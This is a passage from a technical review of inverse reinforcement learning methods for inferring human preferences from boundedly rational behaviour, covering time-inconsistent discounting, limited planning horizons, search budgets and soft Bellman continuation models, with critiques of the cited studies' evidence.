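Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences against which to check the analyst's conclusions. Evans and colleagues instead compared the conclusions with those of human subjects, assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's walk on a scale from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. Other explanations included a desire for variety, a liking for long walks and a simple preference for donuts. But the subjects had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe, and the experimenters supplied the explanations, chosen from the most common answers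 in a pilot study. The ratings therefore show that people find temptation plausible when they already have reason to think that someone prefers the cafe, but not that people can infer that preference from the walk itself.

The second experiment removed both kinds of help. Subjects saw a single episode, without being told what the walker liked or knew, and explained it in their own words. Alice's walk was explained by 31 subjects and Beth's by 40. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories that matched features of the model: not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, wrongly believing that the noodle shop was open, preferring one donut shop to the other, and being naive or sophisticated. Few answers fell outside these categories. Explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences scored higher than those based on time inconsistency, both among the subjects and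 in the model.

The model's score for a category is the likelihood of the walk averaged over all the other unknowns, which lowers the score of explanations that work only in special circumstances. In the table above, a naive planner takes Alice's walk with probability 0.89 if the cafe is worth 7, but the average over the three cafe values is only 0.34. Someone who prefers donuts and doesn't know about the nearer branch would go to the farther one under a much wider range of utilities.

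Evans and colleagues report that the model and the subjects agreed on the three highest-scoring categories for each episode. Since there were four categories, this means they agreed on the lowest, which would happen by chance one time in four. The free answers show more persuasively that temptation occurs to some people without any prompting, although people more often thought of something else.

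The third experiment tested the inference that matters most for learning values. Fifty subjects saw three episodes in which the same person ate twice at the donut shop and once at the cafe, reaching the cafe by Beth's longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and a higher probability if the prior makes very noisy planners less likely. Twenty-seven of the 50 subjects (54 percent) thought the person preferred the cafe.

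Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and give a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points. But with 50 subjects, 7 points is one standard error. The 95 percent interval is about twice as wide, from 40 to 68 percent, so the result is compatible with an even split. If subjects had only counted visits, nearly all would have chosen the donut shop, so the experiment is evidence against that rule, but it doesn't show whether subjects reasoned about temptation or guessed.

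The closeness of 54 percent to 0.59 also doesn't mean much, because 54 percent is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If all 50 subjects had been 59 percent confident that the person preferred the cafe, and each had named the restaurant they thought more likely, all of them would have named the cafe.

Whether a model should be tested against human judgement depends on its purpose. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) presents a method designed to reproduce people's intuitions about others' goals, so agreement with people is the right test for it. An analyst who wants to know what someone actually values needs further evidence, because the observers and the model could make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative to human judgements as a priority for further work.

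### Predicting what a procrastinator will do

An analyst can also test a model by predicting what the demonstrator will do next. The textbook gives an example in which someone has ten days to complete a task. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, each day of delay lowers it by 0.1, and the analyst must infer the reward for finishing. The person waits day after day and does the work at the last opportunity.

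The textbook compares two models. One assumes a non-discounting planner with softmax noise, while the other also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting. With two days left, the non-discounting model gives a probability of only 0.005 that the person will do the work at the last minute, because under that model the waiting suggests that the reward is too small to justify the work. The broader model gives about 0.2. This probability isn't higher because the person might still be a non-discounting planner who doesn't care about the task, or might discount so steeply that even the deadline has no effect.

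When the person does the work, an analyst using the non-discounting model must suddenly conclude that the reward was well above the cost and that the person's choices were extremely noisy, since they passed up a good option so many times. Under the broader model, the analyst also raises the estimated reward but hardly changes the estimate of noise. The record is a textbook example constructed to resemble familiar human behaviour, so it shows how the two models differ but not how often either would predict a real person correctly.

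Allowing for discounting can change the inferred values even if the work never gets done. In another example by Evans and colleagues, someone promises to comment on a friend's paper and then does nothing for a week. The promise carries a small daily penalty, so a planner who doesn't discount and whose choices aren't very noisy would make it only if they were going to do the work. A naive planner might promise in good faith and then keep putting the work off. The inaction lowers the estimated value of helping the friend under both models, but less under the one that allows for discounting, because steep discounting could also explain the delay.

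### Inferring the discount function itself

In Evans and colleagues' method, the discount function has a fixed form and one unknown rate, and the main object is to infer utilities. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, address the opposite problem. They assume that the analyst already knows the rewards and wants to infer the discount function. Their function has two unknown parameters, here called c and m:

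D(t) = 1/(1 + t/c)^m

With m = 1 and c = 1/k, this function is the ordinary hyperbola. Schultheis and colleagues interpret it as the behaviour of a planner that faces a constant risk that the rewards will stop but doesn't know how large the risk is. The planner lowers its estimate of the risk the longer the rewards continue. The estimate at time t is m/(c + t), so with c = 1 and m = 2 it falls from 2 at the start to 0.2 after nine units of time. If rewards can continue indefinitely, m must be greater than 1, because otherwise a steady stream of rewards would have infinite value.

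The data are the moments when the demonstrator switches from one action to another. Just before a switch the old action has the higher value, and just afterwards the new one does, so at the switch the two values must be equal. For any candidate c and m, the analyst can calculate both values at each observed switch and square the difference. The best candidates minimize the sum of these squares. Schultheis and colleagues calculate the values by training a neural network to satisfy a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. A second network estimates how the values change with c and m, which indicates whether to raise or lower each parameter.

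They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with no human subjects. In one, the planner either spends its income for an immediate reward or puts it in a bank account that earns interest. In the other, the planner moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a large one farther away. They generated switching times from known parameters, added noise, and evaluated the sum of squares on grids of 121 and 225 parameter pairs. The sum was low near the true parameters in both tasks, and the calculated directions of adjustment mostly pointed towards them.

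These results depend on what Schultheis and colleagues assume. The analyst knows the reward function, the effect of every action and the general form of the discount function, and assumes that the demonstrator follows the optimal policy. If the analyst overestimated the pleasure of spending, they would have to infer that the planner was more patient than it was to explain when it began to save.

Foresight also makes no difference in this method. At time t, the planner gives a reward at a later time τ the weight D(τ)/D(t). These weights stay proportional to the original ones, so by Lattimore and Hutter's condition the planner never abandons its plan. With c = m = 1 and time in days, a planner who prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30 will still prefer the $110 when day 30 arrives, since the weights are then 31/32 for the $110 and 1 for the $100. Evans and colleagues' naive planner would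 restart its discounting on day 30 and take the $100.

Schultheis and colleagues' planner is therefore resolute, and its plan would be the same whether or not it forecast its own later choices. They use "preference reversal" to mean that the planner chooses differently when it gets similar offers at different times. On day 0 it takes $100 at once over $110 a day later, but on day 30 it waits for the $110 because it now considers the risk smaller. In the investment task, it spends at first and saves later. Describing a person who keeps planning to save and then spends the money would require a different model.

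Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, treat both values and discounting as unknown. In their model, an automated investment adviser observes how a client consumes and invests. The adviser must infer how the client values consumption and final wealth, and how much weight the client gives to different dates, such as the year a child starts college. Cao and colleagues find conditions under which the client's optimal policy determines all of these. But their client also follows one overall plan, because each date keeps its original weight as it approaches.

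Their estimation algorithm covers a narrower case, in which the client discounts exponentially and chooses with softmax noise. They prove that the log-likelihood is concave near the true parameters, so an algorithm that climbs it step by step converges quickly if it starts close enough to them. They demonstrate it on two simulated investment problems. Because exponential discounters never change their plans, this algorithm doesn't need to infer foresight either.

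An inferred discount function may reflect the difficulty of evaluating delayed payments rather than a taste for early rewards. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether this difficulty partly explains the hyperbolic pattern in people's choices. The pattern was stronger when they made the problems more complex, and it was associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own decisions. It also appeared almost unchanged in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. A fitted k may therefore partly measure errors in calculation, and an analyst who interprets it as impatience could predict a temptation that the person will not feel when the reward is close.

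### Later work on joint inference

Recent methods have applied joint inference to larger records of human behaviour, but with different assumptions about planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers a shared reward function and how far ahead people plan in each situation, using records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. "Foresight" here means the number of steps over which a person adds up rewards, not the ability to predict changes in their own preferences.

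On episodes held out of the training data, the new model's most probable action matched the person's actual choice 64.7 percent of the time in the crossing task, against 54.9 percent for a standard method. In the highway task the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 percent. Kim and colleagues also found that measures based on the inferred planning depth correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. Evans and colleagues had no such tests against real behaviour and questionnaires. But these tests cover only predicted actions and planning depth, and a model can predict people's actions well while getting their values wrong, as with the smoker who wishes to quit. The reward function that Kim and colleagues recovered was also consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions are not evidence that the new model describes what people wanted more accurately.

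A person's foresight can also change over the period of observation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues, like others who model human error, assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. The paper instead studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning. A person who gives in at the donut shop on Monday and takes the longer route on Tuesday may have had the same preferences on both days but learned to expect temptation. Evans and colleagues' method gives each demonstrator a single type for the whole record, so it would have to attribute one of the two walks to noise or revise its estimate of what the person likes.

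## Planners who look only a few steps ahead

A hyperbolic discounter gives distant rewards less weight, while a planner with a short horizon gives them none. Skalse and Abate define such a planner by a discount function with D(t) = 1 for t ≤ n and D(t) = 0 afterwards, so it counts every reward up to n steps away in full and ignores the rest. This model could represent someone who doesn't care about the distant future, but researchers more often use it for someone who can't work out what the future holds. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With five actions at each step, there are 25 plans of two steps and almost 10 million of ten.

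### Plans that change as the horizon moves

The horizon moves forward with the planner, so new rewards keep coming into range. Suppose n = 2 and a path forks at time 1. One branch leads to a reward of 1 at time 2, and the other leads to a reward of 5 at time 3. At time 0, the reward of 1 is two steps away and counts in full, while the reward of 5 is three steps away and does not count, so the planner intends to collect the 1. At time 1, the 5 is two steps away, so the planner takes the other branch. Lattimore and Hutter's planner that never stops, which has n = 1, keeps changing its plan for the same reason.

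This reversal is the opposite of a hyperbolic discounter's. The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for $110 but takes $100 when it becomes available, whereas the short-horizon planner plans to take the smaller reward but then waits for the larger one. The ratio D(t+1)/D(t) rises with delay for a hyperbola, but for a cut-off it is 1 at every delay below n and falls to 0 at n. Giving up a small reward for a larger, later one is some evidence of a short horizon, unless the person has only just found out about the larger reward.

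A short-horizon planner could in principle foresee its change of mind, and it would do worse as a result. Suppose that at time 0 it can give up 0.5 to take a closed road that leads only to the reward of 1. A naive planner refuses because it expects to collect the 1 anyway, and it ends up with the reward of 5. A sophisticated planner knows that it would later go for the 5, which it counts as worth nothing at time 0, so it takes the closed road and ends up with 0.5. But a planner can only foresee being drawn to the 5 if it has searched far enough to find it. None of the inference methods that follow model the planner as forecasting its own replanning.

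### Misreading a reward that was out of range

In the fork example, the planner discovers the larger reward in time. Suppose instead that a turning leads to a reward of 1 after one step, the main road leads to a reward of 5 after four steps, and there is no way back from the turning. A planner with n = 2 takes the turning and misses the larger reward.

An analyst watches this and knows that the near reward is worth 1, but not whether the distant one is worth 5 or 0. The analyst gives each a prior probability of one half and assumes full foresight, no discounting and α = 1. If the distant reward is worth 5, the planner takes the turning with probability e/(e + e^5), or 0.018. If it is worth 0, the probability is e/(e + 1), or 0.73. The analyst is now 98 percent sure that the planner doesn't value the distant reward. A second such choice raises the odds to more than 1,600 to 1.

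Under the correct model, the planner takes the turning with probability 0.73 in both cases, so the choice provides no evidence about the value of the distant reward. An analyst who initially considers full foresight and n = 2 equally likely would assign a 34 percent probability to the distant reward being worth 5. To learn more, this analyst needs to see how the planner chooses when the same rewards are at other distances. If the planner heads for the distant reward once it is only two steps away, the probability that it is worth 5 rises to 65 percent.

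### Cut-offs, discount factors and estimates

The analyst might also explain the choice by steep exponential discounting. An exponential discounter prefers 1 in one step to 5 in four steps if 5γ^4 is less than γ, which holds for any γ below about 0.58. But a planner this impatient would also take 1 now over 2 in two steps, whereas the planner with n = 2 would wait for the 2. The two also respond differently to larger rewards. With γ = 0.5, the exponential discounter would stay on the main road if the distant reward were worth more than 8, while the short-horizon planner would ignore it however large it was. Kim and colleagues prove that no exponential discount function, even when rescaled, gives the same weights as a cut-off, because γ^t never reaches zero.

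People who plan a few steps ahead rarely act as if nothing lay beyond. A chess player who looks three moves ahead doesn't treat the resulting position as worthless, but judges it by experience. A planner of this kind chooses the plan with the largest value of

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(n−1) + V̂(s_n)

where r_t is the reward at step t, s_n is the state the planner would reach after n steps, and V̂ is its estimate of everything that follows. At the turning, a planner that estimates the rest of the main road at 3 would stay on it, while one that estimates it at 0.5 would turn off. If V̂ were always exact, the Bellman equation would make the best choice the same at every depth. Depth matters only because the estimates are wrong.

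The estimate gives the planner a direction when its only reward is a distant goal. Without it, a planner that stops looking before the goal would see every first step as equally good. But the estimate is one more unknown for the analyst, since a person who turns off a road may value what is at the end and simply underestimate their chance of reaching it.

### A ten-step horizon on Google Maps

A driver's destination may be hundreds of road segments away, so a model of drivers needs some account of what lies beyond the horizon. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred travellers' values from the 110 million trips that Rawat and Rust mention. Each road segment is a state, each turn is an action, and each segment has a cost that depends on features such as travel time, distance and surface. Their method repeats four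 steps:

1. For the current guess at the costs, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the value v_0(s) of the best route to the destination from every segment s.
2. The method then works backwards n times with a softened Bellman equation, setting Q_i(s, a) = r(s, a) + v_(i−1)(s′) and v_i(s) = log Σ exp(Q_i(s, a)).
3. Simulated travellers start from points on the recorded trip, make softmax choices for n steps, and then follow the best route to the destination.
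4. The method compares the segments on the simulated and recorded trips, and raises the reward of features that real travellers chose more often.

Here n is the number of steps over which the model includes every path, not just the best one. Rewards more than n steps away still matter, because the destination counts from the start. With n = 1, the method reduces to Ramachandran and Amir's, in which only the present choice is noisy. With no limit on n, it becomes maximum-entropy inference, and with n = 0, the traveller makes no errors.

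The choice of n affects which preferences fit a trip. Suppose one turning leads to a junction with two routes onward, each with a value of −10, and another leads to a single route with a value of −9.5. With n = 1, the model compares the best routes, so the single route is better. With n = 2, the junction is better because the model gives it extra value for having two routes, for a total of log(2e^(−10)), or −9.31. If most drivers choose the junction, an analyst would look for some hidden attraction there with n = 1 but not with n = 2.

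Barnes and colleagues found that n = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum-entropy inference. They suggest that people may consider every path within some distance and approximate beyond it. The evidence for this is thin. With their most flexible reward function, the predicted route exactly matched the driver's on 46.8 percent of trips in nine test regions with n = 0, 49.9 percent with n = 1, 50.1 percent with unlimited n, and 50.3 percent with their own method. They call the last improvement statistically significant, but they used a p-value threshold of 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05. The much larger gains of 16 to 24 percent are over a hand-tuned rule based on travel time, so they mainly show the benefit of learning the reward function from data.

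Better routes don't always mean better knowledge of what travellers value, either. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a popular route as private property because it had a gate, though the gate is never closed. The method corrected for this by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This improved the suggested routes, but the reward made up for an error in the map and isn't evidence that drivers like the gate.

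### Inferring how much a person searches

Softmax noise depends on how much each action is worth, not on how hard that is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze that contains a blue star and an orange star. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. When walls make the route to the orange star harder to work out but not longer, it goes to the blue one. The best routes have the same values in both mazes, so a softmax model must give the same probabilities in both. A model with limited search can explain the switch without assuming that the agent's preferences changed.

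Jacob and colleagues give each agent a budget b, which is the amount of computation it does before acting. The budget may vary from one decision to the next, so the analyst averages over it:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) P(a | s, r, b)

The analyst then looks for the reward function r and the distribution P(b) that make the observed actions most probable. Running the planner separately for every budget would be slow, so the method uses planning algorithms that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A single search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 and therefore gives the choice probabilities for all 20 budgets.

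The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rule of thumb, based on the exits' distances and rewards, to judge the squares they could reach. The fitted model predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves in new situations, compared with 20 percent for a softmax model and 16 percent for a model that always searched 20 steps. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, whereas the softmax model's noise parameter was about the same for all five agents.

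These conditions are favourable because the same model produced the data and the analyst knew the form of the rule of thumb. Even so, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose with softmax noise, but the experiment doesn't show that a correct budget leads to correct values. They report how well the method recovered the budgets, but not how well it recovered the value of the exits.

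In Jacob and colleagues' study of human chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as expected if it measures search. The gain in prediction was small. The model predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with about 43.8 percent for an earlier method that varies how players search instead of how much, and 42.1 percent for a model with no search. Chess also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the analyst can assume that both players want to win. Jacob and colleagues first fitted the estimate of each position's value, then inferred only the budgets.

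### Goals behind failed plans

When an agent's goal is unknown, limited search can explain actions that would otherwise be evidence against its true goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze with locked doors, keys that each work once, and three coloured gems. In one case, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key on the first door, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can then never reach the gem. An analyst who assumed the agent planned well would take this as strong evidence that it wanted something else.

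Their planner draws a random search budget, averaging 38 states in most of their experiments. It explores states in a partly random order that favours those with a low total of cost so far and estimated distance still to go. When the budget runs out, it follows the plan that leads to the last state it selected, then searches again from there. It also searches again if something unexpected happens. The estimated distance serves as V̂, so the agent can head for a gem far beyond the reach of its search.

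The analyst starts with many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the method extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to guesses that match the agent's actions, and drops those that don't. Because it simulates only as much planning as the agent has needed so far, it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every possible goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the limited-search model's inferences with the judgements of eight people on ten paths, six of which involved detours or failure. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for a softmax model. The softmax model did badly when an agent turned back to fetch a second key. Under that model, an agent can undo its last few moves by accident, so its inferences still favoured the yellow gem, while those of people and the limited-search model shifted to the blue one.

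The advantage in accuracy is less clear. Three quarters of the way along the path, the limited-search method ranked the true gem first in 74 percent of cases. A softmax method did so in 80 percent, although it was given all the paths in advance to guide its calculations, which is unrealistic. Halfway along, the figures were 74 and 60 percent, respectively. With 150 paths from five human players in two of the tasks, the limited-search method found the right goal 79 and 73 percent of the time.

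The method also depends on the analyst correctly assuming how the planner estimates distance. In a task where agents stack lettered blocks to spell a word, accuracy was 87 percent when the agents estimated distance as the analyst assumed and 43 percent when they used a cruder estimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the cruder estimate makes behaviour more random and therefore harder to interpret under any model, so the mismatch may explain only part of the drop.

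The analyst knew each task's list of three to twenty possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this assumption by using the agent's actions to generate candidate goals. When an agent puts the letter *i* on top of *n*, for instance, the method proposes "pink" as a possible word and tests it against later moves. Both methods infer which goal someone is pursuing, which is a narrower question than how much they would give up to reach it.

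### Foresight that changes with the situation

How far ahead a person plans may vary from moment to moment, for example when a car is approaching. Kim and colleagues' model allows for this by combining one reward function with several policies that plan to different depths. A *router* sets the weight of each policy in a given situation. The policies plan 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead for crossing the road, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps ahead on the highway, where a step lasts a fifth of a second. They fit the model to each participant separately, and it predicted choices in both tasks better than a standard method.

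Fitting takes place in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns a reward function that separates the participant's actions from those of the simulated policies, while each policy learns to earn that reward. A policy of depth n learns from the rewards it actually receives over n steps, and a separate network, called a critic, estimates the value of what follows. The two sides improve together, as in a contest. In the second stage, the reward and the policies stay fixed, and the router learns the weights p(n | s) that make the participant's actions most probable:

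P(a | s) = Σ p(n | s) π_n(a | s)

Suppose that when a car is close, the depth-2 policy would wait with probability 0.8 and the depth-10 policy with probability 0.3. If the router gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the model predicts that the participant will wait with probability 0.6.

This planner is less like a hard cut-off than its description suggests. Kim and colleagues' proof that a cut-off differs from discounting applies to the rewards that a policy sums explicitly, but the critic adds an estimate of all later rewards. They also show that with a perfect critic, the expected learning signal would be the same at every depth, so the policies differ because the critics are imperfect. An inferred depth of 2 therefore means that a participant acted like a policy trained on short sums of reward, which is not quite the same as looking two steps ahead.

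Kim and colleagues' comparison models make it possible to see where the gains in prediction came from. Each figure is the share of actions that a model predicted correctly in new episodes:

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, weights fixed within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, weights vary with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
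| Plain imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Most of the improvement for pedestrians came from limiting the depth at all, while about half of the improvement for drivers came from letting the depth vary with the situation. But plain imitation, which learns to predict actions directly from the situation, did better than every model with a reward function. In the highway test episodes, drivers did nothing at 79.4 percent of the steps, so a rule that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched plain imitation and beaten all the other models, even though it would be useless for understanding drivers.

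The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The rewards learned with and without limited foresight correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When Kim and colleagues retrained their own model from a different random starting point, the two sets of rewards correlated at about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers. For highway drivers, then, changing the assumption about foresight made hardly more difference to the rewards than retraining the same model.

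This is very different from the example of the turning, where the wrong horizon led the analyst to dismiss a reward of 5. One likely reason is that the critics keep distant rewards in the calculation, so no reward is entirely out of range. Both methods also train their policies with the same fixed penalty for collisions, so the analyst supplies part of what the participants want. Agreement between the methods doesn't make either right. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of a participant within one task, and don't claim that it is the true reward or that it would carry over to a different environment.

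The inferred depths are less stable than the rewards. Kim and colleagues measured how much each person's depth shifted when a vehicle was near. When they simulated participants with known shifts and refitted only the router, the rank correlation between the recovered and true shifts was 0.90 for crossing and between 0.72 and 0.84 for the highway. When they retrained the whole model on the real data, the correlation between runs was 0.53 for crossing and 0.20 for the highway. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the policies, which the first test held fixed.

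This weakens the link between planning depth and personality. The correlation with impulsivity was clearest on the highway, where the measure is least reproducible, and had the opposite sign in the crossing task. The correlation with anxiety weakened from −0.30 to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for participants' scores. They also found a correlation of −0.24 in simulations where depth didn't depend on the situation, so the result may reflect a person's usual mix of depths instead of how they adapt their depth to the situation. They suggest testing the measure by putting the same people under time pressure. If the measure tracks planning, the inferred depth should fall while the inferred reward stays the same.

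## Planners whose later choices are noisy

Softmax choice describes how a planner acts at one moment. When an action leads to a further choice, the analyst must also decide how the planner expects noise to affect its later choices. The planner may expect to make no errors later, expect errors and allow for the harm they do, or count later variation as a benefit. All three planners behave identically at the last step, but they assign different values to reaching it.

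### One later choice, three values

Suppose a planner can take a sure payment or go to a canteen that serves two dishes, worth 1 and 0 to it. There is no discounting and α = 1. At the canteen, softmax choice picks the better dish with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731. The value of going depends on the future-self model:

- With an *optimal continuation*, the planner expects to pick the better dish for certain. The canteen is worth max Q = 1.
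- With a *noisy continuation*, the planner foresees its errors and averages over them. The canteen is worth Σ P(a) Q(a) = 0.731.
- With a *soft continuation*, the canteen is worth log Σ exp(Q(a)) = log(e + 1) = 1.313, which is more than the best dish.

Ramachandran and Amir's method calculates an action's value by assuming that every later choice will be optimal. Evans and colleagues assume that later choices will be noisy, and dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy methods use a soft maximum over the later options.

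Changing the menu changes the three values in different directions:

| Dishes at the canteen | Optimal | Noisy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.693 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| 1, 0, 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.475 | 1.744 |

Adding two more worthless dishes to the canteen's menu doesn't change the canteen's value to a planner that expects to choose perfectly. It lowers the value for a planner that expects to pick one of them by mistake, and raises it for a planner with a soft continuation.

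If the planner takes the payment as often as it goes to the canteen, the two must be worth the same to it. Depending on the model, an analyst would therefore value the payment at 1, 0.731 or 1.313 with two dishes, and at 1, 0.475 or 1.744 with four.

The analyst may instead know that the payment is worth 1 and want to infer the value of the better dish. With one worthless dish beside it, the inferred value is 1 under the optimal continuation, 1.28 under the noisy one and 0.54 under the soft one. With three worthless dishes, it is 1 under the optimal continuation and 1.60 under the noisy one, but no value fits the soft one. The soft planner values the three worthless dishes alone at log 3, or 1.10, so it would always prefer this canteen to a payment of 1.

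These differences shrink as choices become more precise. At α = 5, the canteen with dishes worth 1 and 0 has a value of 0.993 with a noisy continuation and 1.001 with a soft one. At α = 0.1, the values are 0.525 and 7.44. The differences also add up over a sequence of choices. At α = 1, ten such choices are worth 10 if the planner expects to take the better dish every time, 7.3 with a noisy continuation and 13.1 with a soft one, so an analyst can make larger errors with long sequences than with short ones.

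### The soft Bellman equation

For any α, the soft continuation replaces the maximum in the usual recursion with a logarithm of a sum:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/α) log Σ exp(α Q(s, a))

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. The logarithm is a smoothed maximum, at least as large as the best single value and close to it when α is large. At the canteen, the logarithm is 1.313, while the average value of the dish chosen is 0.731. Economists and computer scientists have different explanations for the extra 0.582.

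In dynamic discrete choice models, the extra value comes from the taste shocks. These average zero across all dishes, but the diner sees them before choosing, so the shock to the chosen dish averages 0.582. Each added dish gives the diner another chance of a positive shock.

In maximum-entropy models, 0.582 is the planner's bonus for spreading out its choices, equal to the entropy of the probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. They mention an alternative in which entropy represents the effort of finding out which option is best, but it applies only to a single decision. Extending it to sequences of decisions would require a model of what the person learns along the way.

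*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) offers a different defence of the entropy reward. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train or a route with several connections that is slightly faster, but slower if they miss one. Someone who makes mistakes may well prefer the direct train, and Skalse and Abate suggest that rewarding entropy roughly captures this preference for plans that survive mistakes. It does when many of the later actions are good, but it also makes the canteen more attractive when the additional dishes are worthless, which is when mistakes do the most damage. Modelling the later choices as noisy represents the traveller's caution more directly.

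A third way to derive the soft Bellman equation, when each action has only one possible result, is to assume that the planner chooses a whole sequence of actions with probability proportional to exp(α × its total reward). The two sequences that end in a dish have weights of e and 1, which sum to 3.718, and a single payment would need to be worth 1.313 to have the same weight. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) calls this model Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate use the same name for softmax choice with an optimal continuation, so readers can't tell from the name alone which model of the future self a study uses.

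The difference can change which action is more likely. If the payment is worth 1.2 and the dishes are worth 1 and 0, the planner goes to the canteen 45 percent of the time with an optimal continuation, 38 percent with a noisy one and 53 percent with a soft one. With the soft continuation, it turns down the payment more than half the time, even though the payment is worth more than either dish. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that planners who maximise entropy may take suboptimal actions with high probability, which cannot happen when softmax choice compares optimal values.

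Taste shocks and a reward for entropy lead to the same behaviour, but they have different implications for how to help the diner. Removing the usually worthless dish protects a diner whose choices vary through carelessness, but it deprives one whose tastes change of something they sometimes want.

### Menus as a test

One-off choices can't distinguish the three models, but choices between menus can. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, extend the soft continuation with a penalty for the number of options. With α = 1 and n options, a later choice is worth

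V = log Σ exp(Q(a)) − κ log n

where κ measures *choice aversion*. At κ = 0, this is the soft continuation, and the planner welcomes every additional option. At κ = 1, the planner welcomes a new option only if it would choose it more often than it would by picking at random from the enlarged menu.

With κ = 1, the canteen with dishes worth 1 and 0 has a value of 0.620, which is even lower than with a noisy continuation. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret this case as one where attention takes effort. The planner can choose at random without effort, but favouring the better dish requires some. The dish it chooses is worth 0.731 on average, and subtracting 0.111 for the effort gives 0.620.

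In a simple test, the planner chooses between a canteen with one dish and a canteen with two equally good dishes. With a soft continuation and no discounting, it chooses the two-dish canteen two-thirds of the time. With an optimal or noisy continuation, or with κ = 1, it chooses each canteen half the time. The analyst can separate an optimal continuation from a noisy one by adding a worse dish, which only a planner that expects to make errors would give something up to avoid.

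In Fudenberg and Strzalecki's magazine example, a reader can either subscribe or decide each week whether to buy the next issue, and price plays no part. The reader would skip 30 percent of issues. With κ = 0, the reader prefers to decide each week because some issues may not appeal, but with κ above 0.51, the reader prefers to subscribe.

A reader who expects their later choices to be noisy would also prefer the subscription, because each skipped issue would be a mistake. A reader who expects to choose optimally expects never to skip an issue, and so is indifferent between subscribing and deciding issue by issue. Wanting to remove a later choice therefore doesn't prove present bias. A planner may commit because it expects to choose carelessly, whereas a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter does so because it expects its preferences to change.

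Another test is whether a planner prefers to choose early or late. Suppose someone must choose a reward that will arrive on a fixed date, and can choose now or on that date. A planner with κ = 0 prefers to choose now, because choosing has a positive value and discounting makes an earlier benefit worth more. A planner with κ of 1 or more gives choosing a negative value and postpones it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki see people's tendency to postpone decisions as a reason to allow for choice aversion, but they knew of no data on how many people prefer larger or smaller menus, or earlier or later decisions.

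Road networks provide some evidence about menus. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2020) applies the penalty to drivers, who face a new menu at every junction. In its opening example, three routes are equally good, but two share their first road and then split. With κ = 0, a third of drivers take each route, so two-thirds take the shared road merely because it divides later. With κ = 1, half take the shared road and a quarter end up on each branch, which is more plausible if the branches are nearly the same route.

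When drivers are choice-averse, closing one road can also reduce traffic on others. Knies and colleagues simulate a network with two junctions and three routes beyond each, set κ = 1, and close one route. The remaining routes beyond that junction become more popular, while traffic through the other junction falls by 8 percent. With κ = 0, closing a route can never make the others less popular. A planner whose later choices are noisy could behave like the choice-averse drivers, because closing a poor route removes a mistake the planner might make after reaching the junction.

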